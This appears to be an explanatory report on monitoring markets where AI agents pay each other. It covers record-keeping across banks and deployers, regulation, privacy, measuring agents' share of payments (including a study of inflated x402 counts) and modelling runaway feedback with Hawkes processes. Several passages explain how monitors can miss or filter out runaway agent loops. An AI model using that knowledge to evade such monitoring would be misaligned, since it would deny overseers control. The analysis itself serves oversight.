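In the earlier example, the furniture company's agent F-12 pays the consultancy's agent C-7 $40 for a forecast, and C-7 pays the data firm's agent D-3 $6 for port data. This time, the three firms use different banks, and different deployers run F-12 and C-7.

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| F-12's deployer | The furniture company's instructions, the order to C-7 and the forecast that came back | That C-7 bought port data |
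| C-7's deployer | The order from F-12, the purchase from D-3 and the finished forecast | Why the furniture company wanted a forecast |
| Data firm | C-7's request for port data, and $6 | That a furniture company was involved |
| Cloud company | How much computing power each customer used | Usually, what the agents bought |
| Payment network | Two payments, with their times, amounts and accounts | That one payment led to the other |
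| Furniture company's bank | $40 leaving the account | The $6 payment, and what F-12 had permission to buy |

C-7's deployer sees the most, since it sees both payments. But if D-3 bought satellite images from a fourth agent, C-7's deployer wouldn't know. Each deployer sees only its own agent's transactions and the names of the agents it trades with.

The last row describes a problem banks already face. In November 2026 a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The furniture company itself may not know that F-12 exists. The FSB warns of "shadow AI", tools that employees adopt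 without permission, which make it harder for a firm to see and manage its own risks.

Reed and colleagues find the same division of knowledge earlier in the supply chain, among the companies that build the agents. A model's developer knows its limitations but not how people will use it, while the firm that uses the model knows its purpose but may not know the limitations, often because suppliers keep them confidential. Some risks arise only when different companies' technologies interact, so any one company may have nothing to disclose in advance.

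### Joining the records

Shared agent identifiers would let someone with access to all the records map who trades with whom. They still wouldn't link the $6 purchase to the $40 order, because C-7 might serve 300 clients an hour and buy port data for 40 of them.

A job reference number could connect the two. F-12 would create it at random and send it to C-7 with the order. C-7 would pass it on to D-3, along with a second number identifying the order C-7 was working on. If the banks stored both numbers with the payments, an analyst could reconstruct the job as a tree, with each purchase attached to the order that led to it. The analyst could count how many further transactions each transaction triggered, which is the basis of the branching ratio.

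Software engineers already trace requests this way when a single click sets off work in dozens of programs. In 2020 the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard called Trace Context, which puts the numbers in the header of each web request. An x402 payment begins as a web request, so it could carry the same header. Getting competing firms to pass the numbers on and keep them is harder, since most tracing happens inside one company.

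Some purchases also don't fit into a tree. C-7 might buy the port data once and use it in fifty forecasts, so the $6 payment would have fifty causes. Or it might buy data in the morning because it expects orders later. Analysts would need a rule for these cases, and the rule would affect the result. An agent could also drop the number or start a new one, because of a fault or because its operator wants to hide something. Analysts would then see two short chains instead of one long one and underestimate the feedback between agents.

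### What the law already requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

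These rules won't cover most trade between agents. The financial uses on the Act's high-risk list are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, so an agent that buys port data isn't covered. Even where the Act applies, companies keep the logs until an authority makes a reasoned request for them. Six months of logs would also be too short to detect the slow form, unless somebody kept the totals for longer.

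Securities and derivatives law goes much further in joining records. Chan and colleagues point to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifiable information on traders above a certain size to add up their positions across accounts and brokers. The CFTC says these reported positions usually make up 70 to 90 percent of a market. A reporting threshold can therefore exempt small traders and still capture most of the activity.

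The US securities regulator, the SEC, adopted its own large-trader rule in 2011, the year after the flash crash. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register for an identification number. The trader gives the number to every broker it uses, and the brokers attach it to their records. European rules come even closer to an agent identifier. Since 2018, investment firms have had to identify in their transaction reports the person or algorithm responsible for the decision to trade.

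The most ambitious scheme is the US Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows each order for shares or options from the moment a broker receives it until someone executes or cancels it. The SEC required it in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020. It should considerably shorten inquiries like the one into the flash crash, which took nearly five months. But brokers have until the next morning to report, so the trail would be of little use as a warning of a crash that lasts half an hour.

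All of these schemes rely on mandatory reports from a regulated broker between the trader and the market. An x402 payment can go from one wallet to another without such a broker. The nearest equivalents are the facilitators, which are optional, and the companies that issue stablecoins. Because agents' payments are often tiny, a threshold would also have to apply to an operator's total across all its wallets. The SEC makes traders add up their own accounts because no single broker can, and operators could do the same. This would work for honest operators, but someone who had spread a business over thousands of wallets to hide it would be unlikely to declare them.

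### What financial authorities have said about agents

Authorities discussing agents in 2026 have mostly asked who is responsible for them. In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, The Express Tribune reports, and calls for closer oversight where risks are higher. The FSB had recommended in its June draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", but it dropped that recommendation and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

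The draft had also noted that several agents "may interact in unanticipated ways". Ramasamy, in *Response to Consultation*, asked for more detail on this, because financial institutions are already deploying systems in which different AI components handle different stages of a job, and something can go wrong when one hands over to the next. The FSB's guidance covers how a firm manages its own agents. It could improve the records each bank keeps, including useful data on how often agents had to ask a person, but an early warning would also need someone to combine records from different banks.

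The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that covers agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Payment records now lack the first two. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. Reed and colleagues argue that supervisors can't rely on inspecting firms after the fact, because agents are too unpredictable for firms to foresee the risks, and that regulation has to become active instead of reactive. If they are right, supervisors will need some live data as well as logs.

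US policy is less settled. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Earlier that month, lawmakers had discussed agents alongside stablecoins and tokenised securities. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes the need to know who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money. Financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised similar questions on 16 November, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). They wanted institutions to stay accountable for the agents they deploy and to be able to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

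Even if a bank could answer all these questions about its own agents, no one would necessarily know how much agents trade with each other across the economy. Central banks are well placed to find out. The European Central Bank, for example, already collects data from payment firms on the number and value of each type of payment. Once payment messages carry an agent flag, a central bank could count agent payments separately. This would be slow and would leave out many stablecoin payments, but it would provide a baseline for detecting the slow form of runaway.

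### Privacy, trade secrets and power

If people's agents do their shopping and paperwork, a record of what the agents did is close to a record of the people's lives, and it may be easier to compile than a record of the people themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's activity passes through a deployer, which could abuse the data or come under pressure from governments. Cloud companies raise a similar worry because a handful of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

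The researchers' general answer is to give each party the least access it needs. Access can vary in detail, from totals to records without names to fully identified records, and in quantity, from everything to a few records that an investigator has to request. An early warning needs fairly little access. A monitor could detect a burst of payments from totals for each minute, and a long drift from totals for each month, without knowing anyone's name. To measure concentration, it would need to know which wallets belong together, and it would need names once someone has to contact an operator.

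Totals can still give people away, especially in small markets. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise, so that a published figure reveals almost nothing about whether any one participant's data is in it. Formally, a method M provides this protection at strength ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one participant, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

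A smaller ε means stronger protection. To protect a count, statisticians commonly add noise proportional to Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one participant can change the count.

Suppose a central bank counts agent payments, including at most 10,000 from each operator, and sets ε at 0.5. The added noise would typically shift the count by about 28,000 payments. That is negligible in a market of 50 million payments, at less than 0.1 percent, but almost as large as the count itself in a niche with 30,000.

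The cap is a bigger problem for an early warning. If one operator's agents got stuck in a loop and made 5 million payments, the published figure would include only 10,000 of them. Differential privacy hides what any one operator does, so it could hide a loop that the monitor is meant to detect. The central bank could protect individual payments instead of operators, which would need very little noise, but the figures could then expose an operator that makes many payments. A sensible compromise would be to publish the protected figures and let a small group of officials see the exact ones.

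Pooled logs would also contain trade secrets, since they could reveal a firm's suppliers, its prices and the instructions it gives its agents. Business customers already pay for confidentiality. Chan and colleagues list services that keep no logs or let customers delete them, so the companies most likely to send agents to trade may have the least complete records. US derivatives law offers a model for protecting the data that authorities collect. It generally bars the CFTC from publishing data that would reveal an individual trader's positions, so the agency publishes weekly totals by type of trader, and only for markets with at least 20 traders above the reporting threshold. A new agent market might not have 20 large operators, so it could grow for some time before the public saw any figures.

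Removing names from records preserves more detail than reporting only totals. In February 2025, after years of complaints that the Consolidated Audit Trail was a surveillance system and a target for hackers, the SEC exempted brokers from reporting to it the names, addresses and birth years of most individual US investors. Regulators can still follow an investor's orders using a coded identifier, but they have to ask the broker for the name. Agent records could work the same way, with the company that issued the identifier holding the name. Replacing names with codes protects stablecoin payments less, because anyone with the records could match the amounts and times to transfers on a public blockchain and find the wallet.

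Releasing records only on request keeps all their detail and limits who sees them. An investigator would show a compelling need, and an independent adjudicator could decide whether to release the records. This suits an inquiry into a known incident but does little for early warning, because the investigator has to know what to ask for. When a runaway develops slowly, there may be no incident or suspect to ask about.

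Whoever holds the pooled records could misuse them. A payment company could see which markets were growing before its competitors did, and a government could watch its critics. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. Trustees would be slower than a single owner, and if participation were voluntary, the operators with the most to hide would probably stay out. If the authorities needed only simple totals, they could avoid a central pool. Each bank would add a secret random number to its count, and the banks would choose these numbers jointly so that they sum to zero. The total would be exact and no bank would reveal its own count, but nobody could use the total to trace a payment from one bank to the next.

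## Measuring the agents' share of transactions

The simplest measure of an agent economy is the agent share, the fraction of all transactions, by number or by value, that involve AI agents. Banks could calculate it even if they pooled only their totals.

The two can differ enormously, because agents and people spend different amounts at a time. If n is the agents' share by number, and r is the average agent transaction divided by the average human one, their share by value is

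v = nr / (nr + 1 − n)

If agents make 90 percent of the payments in a market at 2 cents each, and people make the rest at $50 each, agents account for less than 0.4 percent of the value. In online shops, the agents' share by value is larger than their share by number of orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports that the average agent order over the late-November sales was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. If agents placed 1 percent of the orders at those prices, they would account for 2.2 percent of the spending.

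A monitor needs to track the agents' share of both the number of transactions and their total value. A loop of two-cent payments could greatly increase the number of transactions while hardly affecting the total value, and an agent that emptied a company's account in one transfer would add only one transaction to the count.

### What to count

Measuring the agents' share of transactions requires a definition of an agent. Gong's definition includes a simple script that can spend money. The blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs tries to separate agents from scripts, but a scheduled script and an agent leave the same record, as Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?* on the company's blog. The broad definition suits the fast form of runaway, since the algorithms of 2010 were scripts too, while the narrow one suits the slow form, in which software takes over decisions that people used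 to make. Retail figures also differ in what they count. Some count shoppers who arrive through a chatbot, some count any sale that AI influenced, and some count only orders that an agent placed.

The share also depends on whether a transaction counts when either party is an agent or only when both are. If agents make up 10 percent of buyers and 10 percent of sellers, and they trade at random, an agent takes part in 19 percent of transactions, but only 1 percent are agent-to-agent. The stricter count is also harder to measure accurately. A monitor that detects 80 percent of agents on each side would detect both parties in only 64 percent of agent-to-agent transactions, if its mistakes on the two sides are unrelated.

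The last decision is which total to divide by. The same agent purchases could be most of the payments on x402 and a negligible part of all online spending. Batching also changes the share. In a market with 1,000 agent payments and 1,000 human ones, the agents' share by number is 50 percent, but it drops to 0.1 percent if a service combines the agents' payments into a single settlement.

Nobody has the data to calculate agents' share of transactions worldwide. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses investment, adoption and electricity demand as proxies for the transition to agents, because globally comparable data on the tasks people delegate to AI and how often they override it do not yet exist. Researchers have measured agents' activity only in particular places, mainly on x402 and in online shops.

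### How classification errors distort the share

Any monitor will misclassify some transactions. Its detection rate, d, is the fraction of agent transactions that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the fraction of human transactions that it flags by mistake. If the true agent share is s, then

observed share = sd + (1 − s)f

Suppose agents take part in 2 percent of 100,000 transactions, and the monitor has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 agent transactions and 2,940 of the 98,000 human ones. The observed share is about 4.5 percent, more than double the true share, and roughly two thirds of the flagged transactions are human. False positives outnumber correct flags because the false-positive rate applies to 49 times as many transactions as the detection rate does.

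An analyst who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

s = (observed share − f) / (d − f)

The estimated share is very sensitive to f, the false-positive rate. For the same observed share, the estimate would be 3.3 percent if f were 2 percent, but 0.7 percent if f were 4 percent. The monitor's owner could measure f by testing the monitor on transactions known to have been made by people. A test on 10,000 of these would typically leave the estimated share uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way, as long as the test shoppers behave like other people.

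Constant error rates also make growth look smaller. If the true share doubled to 4 percent and the error rates stayed the same, the observed share would rise only from 4.5 to 6.1 percent. If the detection rate fell to 40 percent over the same period, the observed share would stay at about 4.5 percent, and the monitor would miss the doubling.

Detection can deteriorate sharply in less than three months. Some shopping agents use a checkout protocol that identifies them to the store, while others, like Comet, use the store's ordinary pages. A monitor that relied on the protocols would have missed 15 percent of the agent orders that Forter found in the week of 7 September 2026, and 80 percent in the week of 23 November.

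A sudden improvement in detection can also look like growth. In the week that Forter first detected Muse, Meta's shopping agent, agent orders were up 229 percent on a month earlier. Meta had launched Muse that month, so much of the rise was probably real. But Forter would have seen a similar jump if Muse had already been shopping for a year and Forter had only then learned to recognise it.

The formula also works for the agents' share of transaction value if both rates are weighted by payment amount, but then a few misclassified payments can distort the result. One human payment of $1 million wrongly flagged as an agent's adds more to the agents' measured total than 49 million agent payments of two cents each.

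### The x402 count

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurement of agent payments so far. They examined every x402 payment they could identify on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 and found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million, about 32 cents each on average. They counted another 49.5 million on the Solana blockchain, worth $9.0 million, using a cruder method because the payments leave less of a trace there.

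Even on Base, no payment carries an x402 label. The USDC contract records an event whenever someone moves coins with a signed authorisation, but services unrelated to x402 also use these authorisations. The researchers therefore counted only events that came through 30 known facilitators. Including the rest would have raised the number of payments by less than 3 percent, but their total value would have been $772 million, more than 17 times as much.

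Ling and colleagues then had to distinguish real trade from operators paying themselves. The usual tests for fake trading look for automated, very frequent payments of identical size. These tests fail here because a genuine agent that pays a tenth of a cent for each use of a data service produces the same pattern. A shared source of funds is also ambiguous, since a legitimate wallet provider may fund thousands of customers' agents from one account. They therefore asked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it.

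The researchers found the groups by linking wallets that the same source had funded, often in identical amounts, or whose addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. A common funder counted only if it dealt almost exclusively with one set of wallets and the "hub" they paid. This rule excluded exchanges and similar services, which send money to unrelated customers. The researchers then sorted every settlement into one of three tiers.

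| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a cluster that let none of it out | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee were in the same linked cluster, but some money left the cluster | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payee was outside the payer's cluster, or the payer had no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

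Almost all of the fictitious tier came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. The rest includes four closed clusters, whose hubs moved $779,489 and sent none of it to anyone outside.

The researchers were strict about calling settlements fictitious, as the largest internal cluster shows. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a hub that advertises as lnpay. The hub sent 98.34 percent of the $415,765 it received back to the funder. The other $6,917 left the cluster, so the cluster's settlements count as internal rather than fictitious. In another cluster, the hub took its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

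### How much was genuine trade

The ledger gives only a very wide range for genuine trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The upper figure is everything outside the fictitious tier, and it drops to $12.8 million if internal settlements don't count as trade between independent parties. The lower figure, less than half a percent of the headline value, is the unattributed money that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers.

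The lower figure, $187,861, is less reliable than the upper one. It is best read as the amount with some positive evidence of genuine trade. The total could easily be higher, because some legitimate sellers don't appear in the catalogue. Some of the $187,861 may also not be genuine, since a payment to a listed seller could come from the seller's own undiscovered wallet.

The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 distinct payees, because two sellers had produced more than three quarters of the listings from templates. Of these payees, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 still replied with a request for payment when contacted.

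To learn more about the unattributed tier, Ling and colleagues had seven people classify a sample of 500 payers by their behaviour, then trained three statistical models on the 438 clear cases. By majority vote, the models flagged 88 percent of the tier's 457,400 payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. In tests on the labelled sample, however, each model identified only 84 or 85 percent of the manufactured payers, so they should flag only about 85 percent of the tier even if every payer in it were manufactured. The 88 percent figure is higher than that, which is a reason to distrust it and suggests that the models' error rates on the sample probably don't carry over to the tier. The researchers treat the figure as a soft estimate and exclude it from their main results, because both people and models may mistake a genuine agent for a fake one.

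### A cheap number to inflate

Producing all 136.7 million settlements would have cost about $356,000 in blockchain fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The estimate ranges from $96,000 to $554,000, and a second sampling method gave $143,000. Facilitators pay these fees, so an operator who sends money in a circle gets nearly all of it back. Operators have reasons to do this, because public indexes rank services by their number of completed transactions and several crypto tokens are marketed on the protocol's growth.

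On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each settlement. Daily settlements fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the data. This is what one would expect if much of the traffic existed only because settlement was free. Some big operators were winding down at about the same time, though, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

Activity was also extremely concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one participant has everything, was above 0.98 for payers, recipients and value. It took 112 wallets to account for half of all settlements, but only three operators once the researchers grouped wallets by operator. Coinbase alone handled 64 percent of settlements. Nine of the accounts that facilitators use to submit payments had almost identical shares, between 3.24 and 3.26 percent, which suggests that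 they were not competitors but one company spreading its traffic evenly.

The payments also looked more like separate stars, each with many wallets paying one hub, than a market in which agents buy from each other. Payments rarely went both ways, and the 40 largest hubs had almost no payers in common. The researchers found very little money moving from one trader through another to a third, as it does when the consultancy's agent buys port data for the furniture company's forecast. They point out that a legitimate business that bills many customers would also look like a star.

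### Timing, and the fall in payers

Human demand usually varies with the time of day. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate. Payers of advertised services outside the known clusters had a median of 0.79, compared with 0.12 for payers in the internal clusters and 0.08 for those in the fictitious tier. Some cluster payers followed a daily rhythm, so real customers may be responsible for part of that traffic.

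This is good evidence of where human demand lies, but a poor test of whether an agent is genuine. An agent that worked all night for its owner would also have a flat pattern, as would one in a runaway loop.

The daily count changed most when operators started or stopped, with some exceptions. The three self-paying wallets raised it by almost 2 million a day on 13 November 2025, and on 28 November all three stopped within two seconds of each other. The growth in October came from an outside event, the launch of PING, a speculative token that people could create by making x402 payments. The release of a new version of the protocol in December had no visible effect.

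While settlements soared in late 2025, the number of payers fell.

| Month | Distinct payers | Settlements per payer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

Total settlements rose sixteenfold, from about 4 million in October to 64 million in November, while the number of payers fell by a third. A monitor that tracked only total settlements would have missed this decline. The payer count measures wallets rather than people, so it may overstate the number of customers.

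### What the ledger can't settle

Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent or about business off the blockchain. The ledger records that money moved, but not whether a server delivered any data. An internal cluster could be an attempt to inflate the numbers or a wallet company's bookkeeping for real customers. The researchers argue that even in the second case the settlements shouldn't count as adoption, just as nobody counts a payment processor's internal entries as sales.

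The grouping of wallets is the most disputable part of the method. To test it, the researchers reclassified as possibly independent every internal cluster that only one kind of evidence supported. This lowered the combined share of the fictitious and internal tiers from 85 to 72 percent of settlements. When they instead removed the largest cluster, the share fell to 62 percent. The exact share is uncertain, but independent trade is a minority of settlements by count under all of these assumptions.

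The study also can't show how many of the payers were AI agents. It separates payments within a group from payments that might be independent, but either kind could come from an agent, a script or a person with an app. Hodge tries to identify the agents. TRM Labs found $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025 to September 2026. After removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, it applied two tests for agents to the remaining $25.6 million.

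Under the permissive test, a payer counts as an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also requires that this pattern lasted for months and that the payer either paid more than one seller or appears in the ERC-8004 registry. Agents' share of transactions by value is 7.5 percent ($1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6 percent ($150,000) under the strict one.

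Both tests rely on the assumption that agents shop around and scripts don't. An agent with one job, such as buying the same weather report each morning, would fail even the permissive test, as Hodge acknowledges, while a script that called several services at different prices could pass. Registration is also weak evidence, since most ERC-8004 entries are placeholders. The range therefore compares two reasonable definitions, and the true share could lie outside it.

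### How the raw counts became news

News reports have often treated the raw totals as a measure of adoption. Value The Markets' *Coinbase's x402 Protocol Reaches 100 Million Transactions in Record Time* cited 72 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days as evidence of "an effective transition to a digital economy" that needs minimal human intervention. Bloomberg likewise reported that agents had made $24 million in payments in 30 days. Both took their figures from the protocol's website.

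In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine checked Bloomberg's figure against blockchain data from the analytics company Allium and found about $3 million for the same period. After an analyst at another company, Artemis, removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles, $1.6 million remained, one fifteenth of Bloomberg's figure. Levine is an investor at the venture firm a16z crypto and is optimistic about agent payments, so he had little reason to make the market look small.

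The website's figures may also have been out of date. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives Bloomberg's 30 days as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Ling and colleagues counted about 145,500 settlements a day on Base in the first half of 2026, or 4.4 million in 30 days. A monthly total of 72 million looks much closer to that of November 2025, when Base alone had 64 million and the three wallets were paying themselves. This is only an inference from the dates, but it would explain a large part of the discrepancy.

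### Agents in ordinary online shops

The best figures for card and online purchases come from counts that several payment and software companies published for the sales between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday in late November 2026. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, compares this with the $40 billion that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. The agents' share by value was therefore about 0.05 percent, or probably slightly less, because Stripe's total has likely grown since 2025.

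Agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016 percent of orders, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). This fits the figure for their share of spending quite well. If agents' orders were 2.2 times as large as other orders, as Forter found, they would make up about 0.04 percent of the money spent. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the three figures may not cover comparable shops. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports only that agents made less than 1 percent of transactions.

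Broader measures give very different figures. International Business Times reports that before the sales, the software company Salesforce predicted AI would drive 21 percent of global spending that week, or $75.8 billion of $357 billion. That is more than 400 times the agent share at Stripe. The two companies cover different shops, but most of the gap arises because Salesforce's figure includes sales that AI influenced, while Stripe's includes only orders that agents placed. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which draws on the company's tracking of visits to US retail sites, reported that traffic from AI services had risen 91 percent in a year. Those visitors may well have been people who asked a chatbot for advice and then made the purchase themselves.

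Growth rates can mislead in the same way. Forter counts orders that an agent completed from finding the product to paying for it, and found 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. But shopping agents had barely existed a year earlier, and Forter published this multiple without the number of orders, so nobody can work out the agents' share from it. Each company also sees only its own customers' transactions. The payment company Adyen (2026) processed $49 billion over the same weekend, and a monitor could not learn from Stripe's figures how much of that agents spent.

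At such low shares, even a very good detector would mostly flag people. Suppose agents place one order in 6,150, and a monitor catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags one human order in 1,000. The observed share would be 0.11 percent, seven times the true one, and almost nine in ten flagged orders would be human. Companies whose own systems carry the agent's order, such as Stripe, are in the best position to avoid this.

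Agents' small share of transactions may have more to do with trust than with technology. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026, Fortune) reports that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions. The share could rise quickly if more people came to trust AI with transactions. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times that early users seemed to be coming back.

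These retail figures all concern agents that buy from ordinary shops. The shops are usually not agents themselves, so the agent-to-agent share of online retail is presumably even smaller.

### What a rising share would and would not show

A rising agent share would show that more of the economy depended on agents, so a fault in them could do more harm. It would also help overseers estimate their workload. If agents went from 0.05 percent to 5 percent of a payment company's transactions, a team that had reviewed every agent payment would need to grow about 100-fold or review only a sample.

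A rise in the agents' share of transactions would not show that people had lost control, since a large agent market can still be well supervised. The share can also rise when agents do nothing new. If agents make 2 percent of payments and people make half as many payments as usual during a holiday, the agents' share rises to 3.9 percent.

A low or steady share can also hide a runaway market. The three self-paying wallets made almost 2 million payments a day at their peak, but they would not have noticeably changed the agents' share of all payments in the world economy. A small runaway market would be just as hard to see in a national total. A monitor should therefore calculate the share for each payment system and each kind of purchase. It should also count operators, not just transactions, to distinguish a rise caused by ten thousand new customers from one caused by three wallets.

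Filtering out fake trade also makes early warning harder. Agents caught in a loop would pay each other around the clock, in small identical amounts, with little money leaving the group. The tests in the x402 study would classify many of those payments as fictitious or internal. Excluding them is right for measuring real trade, but it could remove the runaway activity from the data. The ledger alone doesn't show whether someone is running a loop on purpose or nobody knows about it. The November wallets all stopped within two seconds, which suggests that someone could still switch them off. A monitor would have to keep both the filtered and unfiltered counts and, when the gap between them grew, ask the operator whether anyone was in charge.

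## Measuring feedback between agents

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic about fruit flies. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies starting at $1,730,045.91, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Eisen worked out the pattern by watching the page. Once a day, the cheaper seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, just enough to undercut it. Some hours later, the other seller's software set its own price at 1.270589 times the cheaper one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they rose nearly elevenfold in ten rounds. The more expensive copy was priced at about $2.2 million when the lab first looked and reached $23,698,655.93 ten rounds later, on 18 April.

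Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Eisen guesses that the higher-priced seller had no copy and planned to buy the other seller's if an order came in, which would explain the markup. Neither program checked whether its price made sense. On 19 April the lower-priced seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the other seller's program followed with $134.97. Starting from those prices, the loop would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak.

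These were simple scripts, not AI agents, but a monitor of agent markets could easily miss a similar loop. The scripts made only two price changes a day and needed no sales to keep going, so counting transactions would not have revealed the loop. The rate of price changes would also have looked steady, because each change led to exactly one more, even as the changes grew larger.

### Speed is not feedback

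Transactions per second measure speed, not feedback, which is the extent to which events cause further events. Feedback can be strong even in a slow market, and a fast market can have none. For example, a weather service might sell 10,000 forecasts a second to agents whose owners had each asked for one. The sales would stop if the owners stopped asking. High speed alone is therefore not a sign of instability, though it leaves people less time to react if something goes wrong.

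The doubling time of activity is a better warning sign, but it has the same weakness. If a service's customers double every week, its payments will probably double too, even if no payment causes another. To distinguish this growth from a feedback loop, a monitor has to estimate how many events come from outside and how many are caused by earlier events.

### The Hawkes process

Statisticians often do this with a Hawkes process, a model that Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use it because earthquakes set off aftershocks, which can set off more aftershocks. In words, the event rate is a background rate plus the fading influence of past events. In the simplest version, the rate at time t is

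λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − t_i))

Here μ is the background rate of events from outside, such as purchases that people tell their agents to make. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times t_i. Each raises the rate by nβ, and the effect then fades. The average delay between an event and one it triggers is 1/β, the memory time.

If n is 0.5 and the memory time is one minute, a payment initially raises the rate by 0.5 payments a minute. After one minute, the increase has fallen to about 0.18 payments a minute. Summed over all time after the payment, the increase comes to 0.5 payments. This total is n, the branching ratio, which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

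The branching ratio also determines the total effect of an outside event. The event itself counts as one. It triggers n events on average, each of those triggers n more, and so on, which gives the sum

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

Multiplying S by n gives the same series without its first term, so nS = S − 1, which means S = 1/(1 − n) as long as n is below 1. One outside event leads to a total of 2 events, including itself, if n is 0.5, 10 if n is 0.9, and 100 if n is 0.99. When n is near 1, a small error in estimating it changes the total a lot. If an estimate of 0.95 could be wrong by 0.04 in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 11 to 100.

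At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and activity can sustain itself. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that above 1 the average rate grows exponentially, eventually by a factor of e^(β(n−1)t), but stays finite over any finite time. If one event a minute comes from outside and the memory time is one minute, Sornette's formula gives these average rates.

| Time since the start | Events per minute if n = 0.95 | Events per minute if n = 1.02 |
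|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 19 | 119 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 512 |

After ten minutes, it would be hard to tell the stable market from the unstable one. An unstable market's growth rate depends on the memory time as well as the branching ratio, n. At n = 1.02, activity eventually doubles every 35 minutes if the memory time is one minute, but every 35 days if it is one day.

### Buyers and sellers

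Different kinds of event in an agent market may trigger each other to different degrees. Suppose each action by a buyer's agent triggers an average of 0.6 actions by sellers' agents, such as price changes or offers, and each seller action triggers an average of 1.5 buyer actions. These numbers form a triggering matrix.

| | One buyer event triggers | One seller event triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer events | 0 | 1.5 |
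| Seller events | 0.6 | 0 |

*Hawkes processes in finance*, a review by Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015), gives the general condition for stability. The matrix's spectral radius, here its largest eigenvalue, must be below 1. This eigenvalue is the average factor by which the number of events changes per generation over the long run, so it replaces n.

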